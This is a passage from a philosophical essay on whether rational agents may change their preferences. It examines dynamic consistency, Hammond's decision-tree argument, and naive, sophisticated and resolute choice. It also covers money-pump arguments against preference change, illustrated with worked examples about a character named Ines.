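$$g \preceq f \iff g \preceq_E f$$

### How the axiom fixes later utilities

Suppose the agent maximises expected utility both before and after learning $E$, with probabilities $P$ and utilities $u$ before, and $P_E$ and $u_E$ after. Suppose too that acts can assign lotteries to states, that the agent isn't indifferent between everything, and that once it learns $E$ it ignores what an act would have yielded outside $E$.

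Take any two lotteries $p$ and $q$, and write $u(p)$ for the expected utility of $p$. Let $f$ yield $p$ throughout $E$ and let $g$ yield $q$ throughout $E$, with no difference between them elsewhere. The agent now prefers $f$ if $P(E)[u(p) - u(q)]$ is positive, because everything outside $E$ cancels out. On learning $E$, it prefers $f$ if $u_E(p) - u_E(q)$ is positive. The axiom requires these to agree for every $p$ and $q$. So if $P(E)$ is above zero, $u$ and $u_E$ rank all lotteries in the same order, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result gives

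$$u_E = a u + b, \quad a > 0.$$

The later utility function is therefore the same as the earlier one, except possibly for its origin and unit. This rules out an overnight reversal from $u$ to $-u$, which the representation theorems allow.

The argument for probabilities uses acts that vary within $E$. Since $u$ can now serve at both times, the axiom requires the sums

$$\sum_{s \in E} P(s)\,[u(f(s)) - u(g(s))] \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{s \in E} P_E(s)\,[u(f(s)) - u(g(s))]$$

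to have the same sign for every such $f$ and $g$. If learning $E$ made one state in $E$ likelier relative to another, the agent would reverse its preference between some pair of bets on those states, as Ines did between the office and the park. So the old proportions have to stay the same, which means that the agent has to conditionalise on $E$.

In the economic literature, this is mainly a result about beliefs. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, derived Bayesian updating without assuming Savage's sure-thing principle, the rule that a preference between two acts should not depend on consequences they share. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, gave the first explicit formal proof of the result in a fully subjective framework.

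### What else the result assumes

If $P(E)$ is zero, the agent is indifferent now between any two acts that differ only within $E$, so the axiom would make the agent indifferent between all acts on learning $E$. Dominiak and colleagues therefore restrict the axiom to events with positive probability. They give the example of someone who assigns probability one half to each of heads and tails, and then learns that the coin has landed on neither face. The restricted axiom does not limit what this person should now believe or want.

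The result also depends on the assumption that the agent ignores what lies outside $E$, which economists call consequentialism. Without it, Ines could satisfy the axiom by keeping all her old preferences after searching her home, including a willingness to bet at the old odds that the keys are there. Some versions of the axiom include this assumption. The one in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) covers every pair of acts $f$ and $g$ by comparing $g$ with an act that yields $f$'s consequences inside $E$ and $g$'s outside it. If $f$ and $g$ agree inside $E$, that combined act is $g$, so the agent has to be indifferent between $f$ and $g$ on learning $E$.

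Many authors assume constant utility separately rather than deriving it from dynamic consistency. Dominiak and colleagues have an axiom that information never changes the ranking of lotteries. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, assume a single utility function in their first axiom. Siniscalchi (2011) notes that Bayesian updating ensures dynamic consistency only if the agent's attitudes to risk also stay the same.

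Even when economists relax dynamic consistency, they tend to leave tastes fixed. *Conservative Updating* (2021) weakens the axiom for agents that are slow to change their beliefs, but still applies it when the agent prefers $f$ to $g$ whether or not $E$ occurs. Someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok normally does so whether or not $E$ occurs, and the same goes for preferences between any two lotteries. The weaker axiom therefore still holds utilities fixed, although it allows more freedom in how beliefs change.

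### What could support the axiom

The derivation is valid, but its conclusion about utilities is very close to its premise, since the first step just applies the axiom to acts that yield a lottery throughout $E$. Anyone who thinks Ines may come to care more about her keys will reject the axiom for that reason, so the axiom needs independent support.

One argument for dynamic consistency comes from planning. According to *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, dynamic consistency is implicit in the usual practice of treating a series of decisions as a single choice to which the agent commits in advance. But an agent that could commit itself would carry out its plan even if its later preferences went against the plan. An agent that can't commit itself has a practical reason to want its later preferences to agree with its plan, but it doesn't follow that lacking this agreement is irrational.

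*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021), following Ghirardato, separates a forward-looking condition for agreement, which concerns planning, from a backward-looking one, which requires an agent to be willing to commit now to what it would prefer on learning $E$. If Ines knows that an empty search at home will make her care more about the park, she could restore agreement by resisting the change or by planning today according to tomorrow's tastes, and the axiom gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

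### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond tries to derive the axiom from the idea that a rational agent avoids consequences it could have predicted it would regret. He illustrates this kind of regret in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) with an example of Savage's. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would raise the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trivial until he realises that, if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

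Hammond considers every finite tree of decisions, chance events and uncertain states. For each event, a ranking determines which of two consequences is regrettable. He asks when some rule of behaviour could avoid regrettable consequences in every tree, and in every part of a tree the agent might reach.

Ines's search shows how this leads to dynamic consistency. If the keys aren't at home, she has to choose between the office and the park. One ranking applies to that choice, and another applies to the tree as a whole, where she chooses between two plans that differ only in where she goes if the keys aren't at home. Her choice of trip also determines which plan she follows, so if the rankings disagreed, either trip would be regrettable according to one of them. The rankings therefore have to agree, as the dynamic consistency axiom requires.

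Similar trees yield transitivity and independence. Hammond then assumes that preferences are continuous, that the agent ranks at least three consequences differently, and that the ranking of consequences does not vary with the state. He proves that the agent must then use the same utility function for every event, with probabilities that obey Bayes' rule. His version excludes events of probability zero.

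For the question of changing preferences, the main weakness is that Hammond indexes his rankings by event and not by time. Suppose Ines's tastes change on Tuesday without her learning anything. The event is the same as on Monday, so Hammond's framework has only one ranking for both days. He acknowledges that plans are typically inconsistent over time, but calls this "really irrelevant" because he defines actual behaviour so that it is consistent "by construction". An agent with changing tastes falls outside that definition, and the theorem does not explain why being such an agent would be irrational.

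One could treat the change of taste as an event by adding a state in which Ines comes to love painting. Hammond's conditions would then require her present ranking of what happens in that state to match the ranking she would have once she was in it. On Monday, she would already have to judge that part of her future as a painting enthusiast would. This is a substantial demand. Some people may find it reasonable, but a person indifferent to painting could reject it without contradicting herself.

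Other objections have nothing to do with taste. In an investment example that Hill (2020) models on Daniel Ellsberg's urn, one option pays $10 million if a ball is red and the other pays the same if it is green. As in Ellsberg's original case, suppose that a third of the balls are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on red. If both options also pay out on blue, many prefer green, since two thirds of the balls are known to be green or blue. But once they learn that the ball isn't blue, the two decisions are identical, so no single later preference can match both earlier preferences.

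Hammond concludes that such preferences are irrational. Hill argues instead that the standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better formalisation would remove the conflict. This dispute is about attitudes to uncertainty, and the investor wants money throughout.

Completeness raises a different problem. Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) assumes a rule that always picks out at least one acceptable option. A reader of an online summary of the paper objected that such a rule shows only that behaviour can be described as if the agent had complete preferences. The agent still has to ask whether its preferences over its options should be complete, especially if it is unaware of some possibilities.

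### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent whose preferences will change still has to decide what to do. Suppose Ines has an early hike on Saturday and is invited to a party on Friday night. At six she decides whether to go or stay at home. If she goes, she decides at ten whether to leave or stay until two. She knows that her preferences will have changed by ten, although she will have learned nothing new.

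| Outcome | Utility at six | Utility at ten |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 5 | 5 |
| Go and leave at ten | 10 | 6 |
| Go and stay until two | 0 | 9 |

At six she prefers leaving at ten to staying until two, and at ten she prefers the reverse. This violates dynamic consistency, with an event $E$ that she was certain of all along. There are three well-known ways to proceed:

- A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and ignores the coming change. Ines goes to the party intending to leave at ten, and then stays until two. By her utilities at six, she ends up with 0.
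- A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and treats it as a fact. Ines works backwards from ten o'clock, sees that she would stay until two, and compares 0 with the 5 she would get at home. She stays at home.
- A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out. Ines goes to the party and leaves at ten, which is worth 10 by her utilities at six.

The economist Robert Strotz began the modern discussion in the mid-1950s by studying preference changes that the agent foresees with certainty. His solution, consistent planning, is an early form of sophisticated choice. Theorists typically interpret consistent planning as a game between "multiple selves" of one person (Siniscalchi 2010, *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*). Hammond gave a more general treatment in 1976, and the philosopher Edward McClennen developed the case for resolute choice in 1990.

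Sophisticated choice protects Ines from the naive chooser's late night by keeping her at home. But staying at home is worse than the resolute plan of leaving the party at ten, both by her utilities at six (5 against 10) and by her utilities at ten (5 against 6). At ten, however, staying until two is worth 9 and leaving is worth 6, so to follow the resolute plan she has to act against her preference at that moment. If the earlier plan gives her a reason to leave, then rational choice at ten depends on more than the options still ahead of her. Hammond's argument excludes that possibility, because under his rule behaviour depends only on the remaining part of the tree.

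These methods can agree even when utilities change. If staying until two were worth only 5.5 at ten o'clock, Ines would leave at ten on all three methods, even though her utilities had changed. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated choice produce the same plan for consuming a single good, and a utility function with unchanging tastes can represent that plan. So someone who carries out their plans may still have changed what they want.

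### What the standard models leave out

In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn argues that trees like this one can't settle the debate between sophisticated and resolute choice. The usual models attach a set of options, probabilities and utilities to each decision point. Spohn constructs pairs of situations that fit the same model but seem to call for different choices.

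In the first pair, only beliefs change. A patient has an even chance of having a serious disease. Treatment is worth 2 if she has it and −2 if she doesn't, while going untreated is worth −10 if she has it and 2 if she doesn't. Without more information she should accept treatment, which has an expected utility of 0, compared with −4 for going untreated. A nearly free test has a 25% chance of proving that she has the disease, a 25% chance of proving that she doesn't, and a 50% chance of showing nothing. She should take it, since it raises her expected utility to 1.

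In the second situation, a traveller knows that his train leaves at either eight or eleven. Arriving early or late at the station has the same utilities as accepting or refusing treatment. He can write down both times tonight. If he doesn't, there is a 50% chance that he will forget one of them and wake up certain of the other. His possible beliefs tomorrow have the same probabilities as the patient's, yet he should obviously write the times down.

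This pair is less convincing than it looks, because forgetting one of the times presumably has nothing to do with when the train leaves, whereas the test result depends on whether the patient is ill. If the traveller wakes up certain of eleven, the train still has an even chance of leaving at eight, and arriving late has an expected utility of −4. The traveller has a 25% chance of waking up certain of eleven, so failing to write down the times has an expected utility of −1 instead of 0. A model that includes how the traveller's later beliefs relate to the truth can therefore distinguish the two cases.

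Spohn's second pair of cases is harder to dismiss, because it involves a change in what the person wants. In the first case, someone reads a glossy travel brochure in the evening and longs for a trip that costs €3,000. They can resolve to book it in the morning, or sleep on it and risk losing their enthusiasm. In the second, someone is about to walk down a street of hawkers whose goods seem to them not worth even €5. They can ignore the hawkers, or listen and risk wanting to buy. In both cases, satisfying the person's present preference has a utility of 1, failing to satisfy it has a utility of 0, and leaving the matter open brings a 50% chance that the preference will reverse. By their present utilities, the first person should resolve to book and the second should ignore the hawkers. Ignoring the hawkers does seem reasonable, but so does sleeping on the trip.

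Spohn suggests that the missing element is whether the person regards their later position as better or worse for making the decision. Learning something or calming down usually makes it better, and forgetting or falling for a sales pitch usually makes it worse. He doesn't claim that every case has an objective answer, and some people might trust their rare moments of excitement more than their sober moods.

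A defender of the usual models could redescribe the outcomes, for instance by saying that the brochure reader wants a trip they will still be glad of tomorrow. Spohn accepts that such repairs may work for his examples, but expects more elaborate examples to bring the problem back. The redescription also has to include the person's opinion of their later self, which he says is missing. The same opinion matters at the party. Ines has a good reason to stick to her plan if she thinks that by ten she will be tipsy and easily led, but much less reason if she thinks she tends to undervalue her friends when she is alone at home. Dynamic consistency would rule out both changes of preference.

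### When the possibilities themselves change

All these arguments compare two preferences between the same pair of acts. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who could release a moth to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers two states, one in which the moth would eat the cactus and one in which it would not. Releasing the moth, $f$, eradicates the cactus in the first state and wastes resources in the second. Carrying on as before, $g$, leaves the cactus thriving in both. Suppose she prefers $f$, and then it occurs to her that the moth might also eat native plants.

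She has not learned that any event in her old table occurred, so there is no $E$ to condition on. She can make a new table that divides each old state according to whether the moth would attack native plants. In the new table, "release the moth" assigns consequences to four states, and in two of them the consequence includes a harm that was not in the old table. It is therefore a different act from $f$, despite having the same name.

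Hammond assumes a fixed set of states and leaves decision trees that grow in unforeseen ways to later work. He adds that in such trees an agent needs to be free to depart from its original plan. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, connects preferences before and after such unforeseen changes, but with axioms written for that purpose.

Suppose the conservationist now prefers not to release the moth. If we match acts by name, she has reversed her preference. If we match them by their consequences, $f$ corresponds to releasing a moth that is certain to leave native plants alone, and she may prefer that as much as ever. Dynamic consistency doesn't determine which comparison is right, because it applies only once we have matched the old acts to the new ones.

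## Money-pump arguments against changing one's preferences

Dynamic consistency would gain independent support if violating it led agents to knowingly accept avoidable losses. Money-pump arguments try to show this kind of result. The best-known ones concern preferences that form a cycle at a single time, and they must be revised before they apply to preferences that change.

### The pump against cyclic preferences

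Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the original example from 1955. A job candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because each time he gets more prestige for slightly less money. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. He holds contract A when the dean offers to exchange it for C for a $20 fee. The dean then offers to exchange C for B, and finally B for A, for another $20 each. The candidate accepts all three offers and ends up with the contract he started with, $60 poorer.

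If the candidate knows the whole sequence in advance, he can reason backwards from the last offer. He would accept it, so accepting the second offer would leave him with A minus $60, while declining the second would leave him with C minus $20, which he prefers. He therefore stops after the first exchange, having paid $20 for a contract he likes better than A.

Foresight doesn't always protect an agent from a money pump, though many philosophers once thought it did. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a trader who repeats any offer that the agent declines. Suppose the dean does this and makes three offers in total. If the candidate declines an offer, he ends up having made one fewer exchange than if he had accepted, and one more exchange always gets him a contract he prefers, even after the fee. So he accepts all three offers and loses his $60.

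Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later designed a pump that collects the payment first. The candidate holds A, and the dean offers to propose no trades in return for a small fee. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B for A, and if he refuses that too, C for A. He would accept C at the last step, so at the second step he would take B rather than end up with C. At the first step he is therefore choosing between B and A minus the fee, and he pays because he prefers the latter. He could have kept A for free by declining every offer.

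In all these cases the candidate's preferences stay the same. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in revising one's preferences, and he thinks that a candidate who escapes exploitation by the dean by giving up the cyclic preferences has learned the lesson of the argument. An argument against changing one's preferences needs a different money pump, because an agent whose preferences change between Monday and Wednesday can have transitive preferences on both days.

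### Two pumps against change

Suppose Ines holds a ticket for Saturday's ballet (B). On Monday she values the opera (A) at 10, the ballet at 5 and each euro at 1. By Wednesday she values the ballet at 10 and the opera at 5, although she has learned nothing new. On Monday a trader offers her an opera ticket for her ballet ticket and €1, and she accepts. On Wednesday he offers her the ballet ticket back for the opera ticket and another €1, and she accepts again. She ends up with her original ticket and €2 less (B−2), which is worse than B by her preferences on either day.

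Ines avoids this swap pump if she foresees how her tastes will change. She can then see that buying the opera ticket leads to B−2, which is worth 3 to her on Monday. Declining leaves her with B, which is worth 5, so she declines.

Suppose instead that she starts with the opera ticket. The trader tells her that on Wednesday he will offer to swap it for a ballet ticket at no charge. For €1 today, he will sell her a binding promise not to make that offer.

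| Outcome | Utility on Monday | Utility on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the opera ticket and pay nothing (A) | 10 | 5 |
| Pay for the promise and keep the opera ticket (A−1) | 9 | 4 |
| Pay nothing and take the ballet ticket on Wednesday (B) | 5 | 10 |

Ines knows that she would accept the exchange on Wednesday, so on Monday she is choosing between 9 and 5, and she pays. She ends up with A−1. If she had declined both offers she would have had A, which she prefers to A−1 on both days. In this protection pump, foresight is what makes her pay. (The pump depends only on the order of the outcomes within each column, so it doesn't require comparing Monday's units with Wednesday's.)

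Her decision to skip the party had the same structure. The protection pump adds a trader who profits from the conflict between her earlier and later preferences.

It also closely resembles the pump that collects the dean's fee first. Exploiting the cyclic candidate takes three contracts, but exploiting Ines takes only two tickets, because her change of taste completes the cycle. Any reversal of a strict preference would make her exploitable, as long as she foresees it and will be free to act on it. If she prefers A to B on Monday, she should be willing to pay some small price to have A rather than B. Her loss is limited, however. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz have a version of their pump that takes over a million dollars from an agent with cyclic preferences, whereas Ines would never pay more than 5 for the promise, because the difference between the tickets is worth only that much to her on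 Monday.

A familiar objection to backward induction is that it makes agents trust their own future rationality even at points they could reach only by a mistake. If Ines had already made one mistake, she might reasonably doubt that she would choose sensibly afterwards. The protection pump avoids this problem for a reason that Gustafsson gives for the dean's version. If it were rational for Ines to decline the promise, she could reach Wednesday without having made any mistake. On Monday, she would then have no reason to doubt that she would choose rationally on Wednesday, which means taking the ballet ticket. But if she expects to take the ticket, declining the promise on Monday isn't rational, which contradicts the assumption that it was.

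### What Ines and the trader know

A trader who knows more than his customers can make money from rational people, so Gustafsson and Rabinowicz both require the agent in a money pump to know at least as much as the exploiter. The swap pump can't meet this condition and still work. If the trader knows that Ines's tastes will change and she doesn't, he is profiting from her ignorance. If she knows too, she declines the swap.

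Suppose that nobody foresaw the change in Ines's preferences. The trader sells her an opera ticket on Monday and happens to find on Wednesday that she will pay to reverse the deal. She ends up with B−2, having lost €2, but people whose tastes never change can suffer the same loss. If Ines's tastes stayed the same but she heard after buying the opera ticket that the star singer was ill, she might well pay to change back. She would also end up with B−2, only because she bought the ticket before hearing the news. Ending up with B−2 is therefore not by itself evidence of irrationality.

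The protection pump does distinguish between these two kinds of change. Suppose the opera is worth 10 to Ines if the star sings and 0 if an understudy does, while the ballet is worth 5 either way. On Monday she thinks there is an 80% chance that the star will sing, and she will find out on Wednesday. If she leaves the exchange open, she will keep the opera ticket if the star is singing and take the ballet ticket otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. If she buys the promise, she must keep the opera ticket, for an expected utility of 8 − 1 = 7. So she won't buy the promise, and would even pay up to 1 to keep the exchange available. This is a derived preference change, and on Monday she already agrees with what she will do when she hears the news.

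The pump can work even if Ines isn't certain that her tastes will change. Suppose she goes back to her original tastes and thinks on Monday that they will reverse with probability $p$. Leaving the exchange open is then worth $10(1 - p) + 5p = 10 - 5p$, which is less than 9 if $p$ is above 0.2, so above that threshold she pays the trader's price of €1. A trader who asks for less can sell to people who think a reversal is less likely. Ines doesn't need to know what she will come to like, as long as she expects to exchange the opera ticket for something she now thinks is worse. But if the possibility of a change has never occurred to her, or she gives it no probability, she has no reason to pay the trader, however drastic the change turns out to be.

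### Choosing one step at a time

Ines could save both her euro and her opera ticket by resolving on Monday to keep the ticket and then doing so on Wednesday. Gustafsson considers six accounts of how such resolute choice might work and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. His replies to four of them are directly relevant to her case.

On the simplest account, she sticks to the plan even though she prefers not to. Gustafsson replies that her preferences are meant to cover everything she cares about, so acting against them is irrational. Even if the plan served her ends when she made it, it doesn't serve the ones she has when she has to act. This reply is, if anything, stronger when preferences change. The candidate with cyclic preferences still has all the preferences he had when he made his plan, whereas by Wednesday Ines has lost the preference that made keeping the opera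 ticket attractive.

Adopting the plan might instead change what Ines will prefer later. According to Rabinowicz, McClennen holds that a resolute agent isn't tempted to deviate because committing to a plan alters the agent's judgements at later steps. On this account, a resolute agent with cyclic preferences avoids exploitation by changing its preferences, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use money pumps against preference change in general. Gustafsson replies that an agent who has to abandon its preferences to escape exploitation has not vindicated them. If Ines's resolution worked this way, she would keep preferring the opera, so there would be no reversal to defend.

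If the plan leaves Ines unable to deviate, then making it is an extra option on Monday, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. Gustafsson points out that the original problem did not include such an option, and that the money pump works again if using it costs enough. The trader's promise is such an option, at a price of €1. If Ines could bind herself for free, she would do so and would not pay the trader.

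McClennen discusses money-pump arguments against changing one's preferences in "Exploitable Preference Changes", a chapter of the collection *Preference Change*. Gustafsson cites him for the idea that agents may care whether they stick to their plans, or whether someone is pumping them, and that the outcomes should then include these facts. For example, Ines might prefer "opera, as planned" to "ballet, after going back on my plan" even when she prefers ballet to opera. Gustafsson objects that such preferences are irrational. He argues that having made a plan is no reason to carry it out, and that a lost chance to have something for free is a sunk cost.

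That seems too harsh. Someone who takes pride in doing what they set out to do doesn't look confused, and they might value that pride more than an evening at the ballet. But nobody has to take such pride. If Ines doesn't care about her past plans, McClennen's suggestion doesn't help her, and her later choice of the ballet remains sensible by her own standards.

Isaac Levi resisted money pumps and their counterparts for beliefs on different grounds. He held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so people can't assign probabilities to the options they are currently choosing among. His view suggests a dilemma for the protection pump. If Wednesday's decision is already up to Ines on Monday, she can decide then to keep the ticket, and she can't predict that she won't. If it isn't up to her yet, she may predict it, but keeping the opera ticket for free is not one of her options on Monday. Either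 way, she never turns down a free ticket that she could have chosen.

Gustafsson considers the second half of this dilemma in the cyclic case, where he grants that the agent's first choice looks rational. He instead faults the structure of the agent's preferences, which prevents the agent from securing the better outcome. Similarly, Ines can't secure A on Monday because her tastes on Wednesday will conflict with her present ones. But this explains her difficulty without showing that she is to blame for it.

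Rabinowicz offers a compromise in which an agent chooses the best of the plans that it expects to carry out if it adopts them. If Ines knows she has the willpower to keep the ticket, that plan is open to her and costs nothing. If she knows she lacks it, she should pay. Self-control is useful to her, but he sees no reason to treat it as a requirement of practical rationality. What it is rational for her to do on Monday depends on her beliefs and values on Monday, including her beliefs about her own willpower.

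### One person or two

Ines pays for something she could have kept for free, although she is fully informed and chooses sensibly at each step. Rabinowicz doubts that such a loss shows that an agent is irrational, even when her preferences are cyclic. An attitude can have bad consequences and still be well grounded, and he thinks a verdict on it has to consider both its consequences and its grounds. Ines may have good reasons for liking opera on Monday and ballet on Wednesday, and the trader's profits don't affect those reasons.

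In a 1991 discussion of similar arguments about beliefs, David Christensen compared a person whose opinions change over time to two people who hold those opinions simultaneously and share a bank account. A series of bets that exploits the one person will also exploit the two. Rabinowicz extends the comparison to preferences. A wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader exchanges x for y with the wife, y for z with the husband, and z for x with the wife, charging a small fee each time. The couple has paid three times to get back to x, although neither of them has cyclic preferences and both can see what the trader is doing.

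The protection pump also translates to the case of a couple. The wife prefers the opera, the husband prefers the ballet, and they share one opera ticket. She knows that he will exchange it on Wednesday if he gets the chance, so she pays €1 to stop him. Both would rather have the opera ticket and the euro than the opera ticket alone. Game theorists call this a trust game. The first player does well by trusting the second only if the second passes up a better result. If the first player doesn't expect that, she settles for an outcome that is worse for both. The couple would benefit from trusting each other more, but we wouldn't call either one's preference irrational.

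Gustafsson has an answer to comparisons of this sort, but it works only for preferences that stay the same. Brian Hedden defended agents who fall for money pumps by pointing out that rational players in a prisoner's dilemma also end up with a result that is worse for both of them. Gustafsson replies that the players get into difficulty because they want different things. In a classic money pump, the agent's temporal stages (the agent at the first offer, at the second, and so on) all have the same preferences, and each knows what the earlier ones did, so one would expect them to avoid a loss that they all regret. This reply doesn't defend the money pump against changing preferences from Hedden's comparison, because Ines on Monday and Ines on Wednesday want different things.

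Rabinowicz notices the same difference. An agent that expects its judgement to get worse may have good reason to hold attitudes that expose it to exploitation. An agent with a stable preference cycle doesn't have this reason, because it expects its preferences to stay the same.

The two-person comparison isn't perfect. Ines on Monday can influence what she will want on Wednesday much more than most wives can influence their husbands' tastes, and she will have to live with the result. People also make plans and rely on themselves to carry them out, and Rabinowicz accepts that agents of this kind must be somewhat integrated over time. But he thinks this integration needn't be very extensive, and someone who moves from opera to ballet once in her life is still integrated enough to plan. The possibility of losing a euro gives Ines a reason to try to reconcile her earlier and later preferences,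 much as shared finances give couples a reason to talk before they spend. This reason is practical, and its strength depends on how much she stands to lose and how likely she is to meet such a trader.

### Wanting pain to be over

Some changes of preference are regular enough to predict from the calendar. Most of us would rather have a painful experience behind us than ahead of us, even if the one behind us was longer. *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) shows how to exploit this bias.

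He starts from a case of Derek Parfit's. A patient enters hospital on Monday and will have either a painful four-hour operation on Tuesday or a painful two-hour one on Thursday, with amnesia afterwards. On Monday, when both possibilities lie ahead, she hopes for the shorter operation. On Wednesday she can't remember whether she has had an operation, and hopes that she had the longer one yesterday. Her preference has reversed, but this looks harmless because she can't act on her new preference. Nothing she does on Wednesday will change what happened on Tuesday.

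Dougherty makes it harmful by adding aversion to risk. In his version, the early course of treatment is four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late course is three hours on Thursday. The patient thinks the two courses are equally likely. She is also willing to accept an at least slightly worse average outcome for any reduction in the gap between the better and worse outcomes of an even gamble. For example, she might exchange a ticket with an even chance of $20 or nothing for one with an even chance of $10.90 or $8.90, which is worth ten cents less on average. The hospital offers her one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, and she knows about both from the start. The table shows, in minutes, how the pills affect her pain on Thursday.

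| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Pain on Thursday without pills | 60 | 180 |
| Effect of Monday's pill | −29 | +31 |
| Effect of Wednesday's pill | +30 | −30 |
| Pain on Thursday with both pills | 61 | 181 |

On Monday the early course is the worse one, with five hours of pain in total against three. Monday's pill changes these to 4 hours 31 minutes and 3 hours 31 minutes. This shrinks the gap from two hours to one but adds a minute of expected pain, and we can suppose that she accepts the trade. By Wednesday any pain on Tuesday is over and she has stopped minding it, so the late course is now the worse one. She has 31 minutes still to come if she is on the early course and 3 hours 31 minutes if she is on the late one. Wednesday's pill changes these to 1 hour 1 minute and 3 hours 1 minute, which narrows the gap by an hour without adding to the expected pain, so she takes it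 too. Whichever course she is on, she suffers one minute more than if she had refused both pills.

Foresight doesn't help her, because each pill is worth taking at the time whatever she does about the other. If she has refused Monday's pill, Wednesday's still reduces her risk, and if she knows that she will take Wednesday's, she has all the more risk to insure against on Monday. Her rankings of the four possible results are:

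- On Monday: only Monday's pill, neither, both, only Wednesday's pill.
- On Wednesday: only Wednesday's pill, neither, both, only Monday's pill.

As Dougherty notes, these are the preferences of two players in a prisoner's dilemma. She always prefers taking neither pill to taking both, but she cannot choose between those two results on either day.

Dougherty anticipates the reply that rationality doesn't govern how preferences at different times fit together, since young liberals often predict that they will be conservative in middle age and nobody finds this irrational. He answers that someone whose politics have changed no longer endorses their earlier preferences, whereas the patient endorses both her earlier and her later ones. On Monday she thinks it will be appropriate to prefer the early course on Wednesday, and on Wednesday she thinks it was appropriate to hope for the late one on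 Monday. He adds, crediting Lara Buchak, that an agent who endorses the preferences of all her temporal stages ought to act like a unified entity.

This distinction is plausible, but people on both sides of it can be exploited. A liberal student who foresees a conservative middle age might pay a fee now to tie up a donation that he would otherwise redirect at fifty, and the protection pump could exploit him just as easily as Ines. If he is rational and the patient isn't, the difference must be that she endorses conflicting preferences, since both of them can lose. Dougherty's argument may therefore count against a lasting attitude that produces predictable reversals, but not against an ordinary change of mind.

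### Preferences over whole histories

Suppose that every Friday Ines pays €1 to exchange her city bike for a mountain bike, and every Monday she pays €1 to change back. By Monday evening she has the bike she started with and €2 less, just like someone caught by the swap pump. But no one has exploited her, because her €2 bought a weekend with a mountain bike, which is what she wanted all along.

Examples like this support an objection to all arguments against preference change. Perhaps our preferences are really about complete histories of the world, not states of affairs at a time. Every day of the week, Ines prefers histories with a city bike on weekdays and a mountain bike at weekends, so what looks like a change in her preferences may be one constant preference applied to different dates.

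The objection is right about the bikes, but it fails for the tickets, because both are for Saturday and Ines gains nothing from owning one on Tuesday. To show that her preference hasn't really changed, we would have to include more in the histories, such as her own tastes. Suppose that on both Monday and Wednesday she wants to see whichever show she will enjoy more on the night. Then on Monday she values seeing the ballet after coming to prefer it at 10, and seeing the opera in that state at 5. Paying for the promise would leave her with 4 instead of 10, so she keeps her euro. The protection pump doesn't work on her because her preferences between histories stay the same when her taste changes.

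So the money pump works only against people whose earlier and later preferences conflict over the same histories, where a history includes any change of taste. Ines would be one of them if on Monday she thought losing her love of opera would be a kind of decline, and wanted to spend Saturday at the opera even if she no longer enjoyed it.

Gustafsson warns against describing histories in so much detail that nobody's preferences ever conflict. This would excuse any behaviour, since a fine enough description can always make two apparently identical outcomes different. He proposes to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Consider Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to handing it over without a toss. When the coin comes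 up for Abigail, she prefers to give the treat to Abigail. She cared about fairness all along, which explains her apparent move from indifference to preference. Abigail's getting the treat fairly differs from Benjamin's getting it unfairly, and by Gustafsson's test this difference counts because a rational person may care about it.

The problem with his test is that it depends on a prior view of which concerns are rational. He uses it to rule out caring about one's past plans for their own sake, but McClennen's resolute agent cares about them a good deal. So people who disagree about which concerns are rational will also disagree about whether an agent's preferences have changed.

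Dougherty's patient changes her preferences even if preferences range only over whole histories. On Monday she prefers the history with three hours of pain on Thursday, and on Wednesday she prefers the one with four hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. She is comparing the same two histories on both days, and only her position within them has changed. Her desire for pain to be over may have stayed constant, but that desire is about where she is in a history, so it can't be a preference between histories.

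### Which preference is at fault

The trader can make his sale only if Ines has both of her conflicting preferences. If she still preferred the opera on Wednesday, she would have nothing to protect herself against, and if she already preferred the ballet on Monday, she wouldn't pay to keep her opera ticket. The protection pump therefore shows, at most, that something is wrong with the combination. Since it treats the two preferences symmetrically, it doesn't show that she should keep the older one.

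The argument against cyclic preferences is also an objection to a combination, since any two of the candidate's three preferences would be harmless. But the candidate has all three at once and can see that he needs to give one up, whereas Ines never has both of hers at the same time. On Monday she can try to prevent the change, or ask herself whether her present taste deserves so much protection, but only if she sees the change coming.

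Dougherty lists four ways to respond to the patient's case: accept that rational people can be exploited in this way, reject the combination of the bias towards the future and the aversion to risk, reject that kind of risk aversion, or reject the bias. Somewhat hesitantly, he chooses the last. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?*, a later paper on his argument, also concludes that it is irrational to combine the bias with strong risk aversion, which it defines as a willingness to give something up to make the worst outcome less bad. That conclusion alone doesn't settle which of the two attitudes a person should drop. Rejecting the risk aversion has drawbacks too, since it would cast doubt on ordinary choices such as insuring a house against fire. As Dougherty points out, people who do this usually know that the insurer expects to make a profit.

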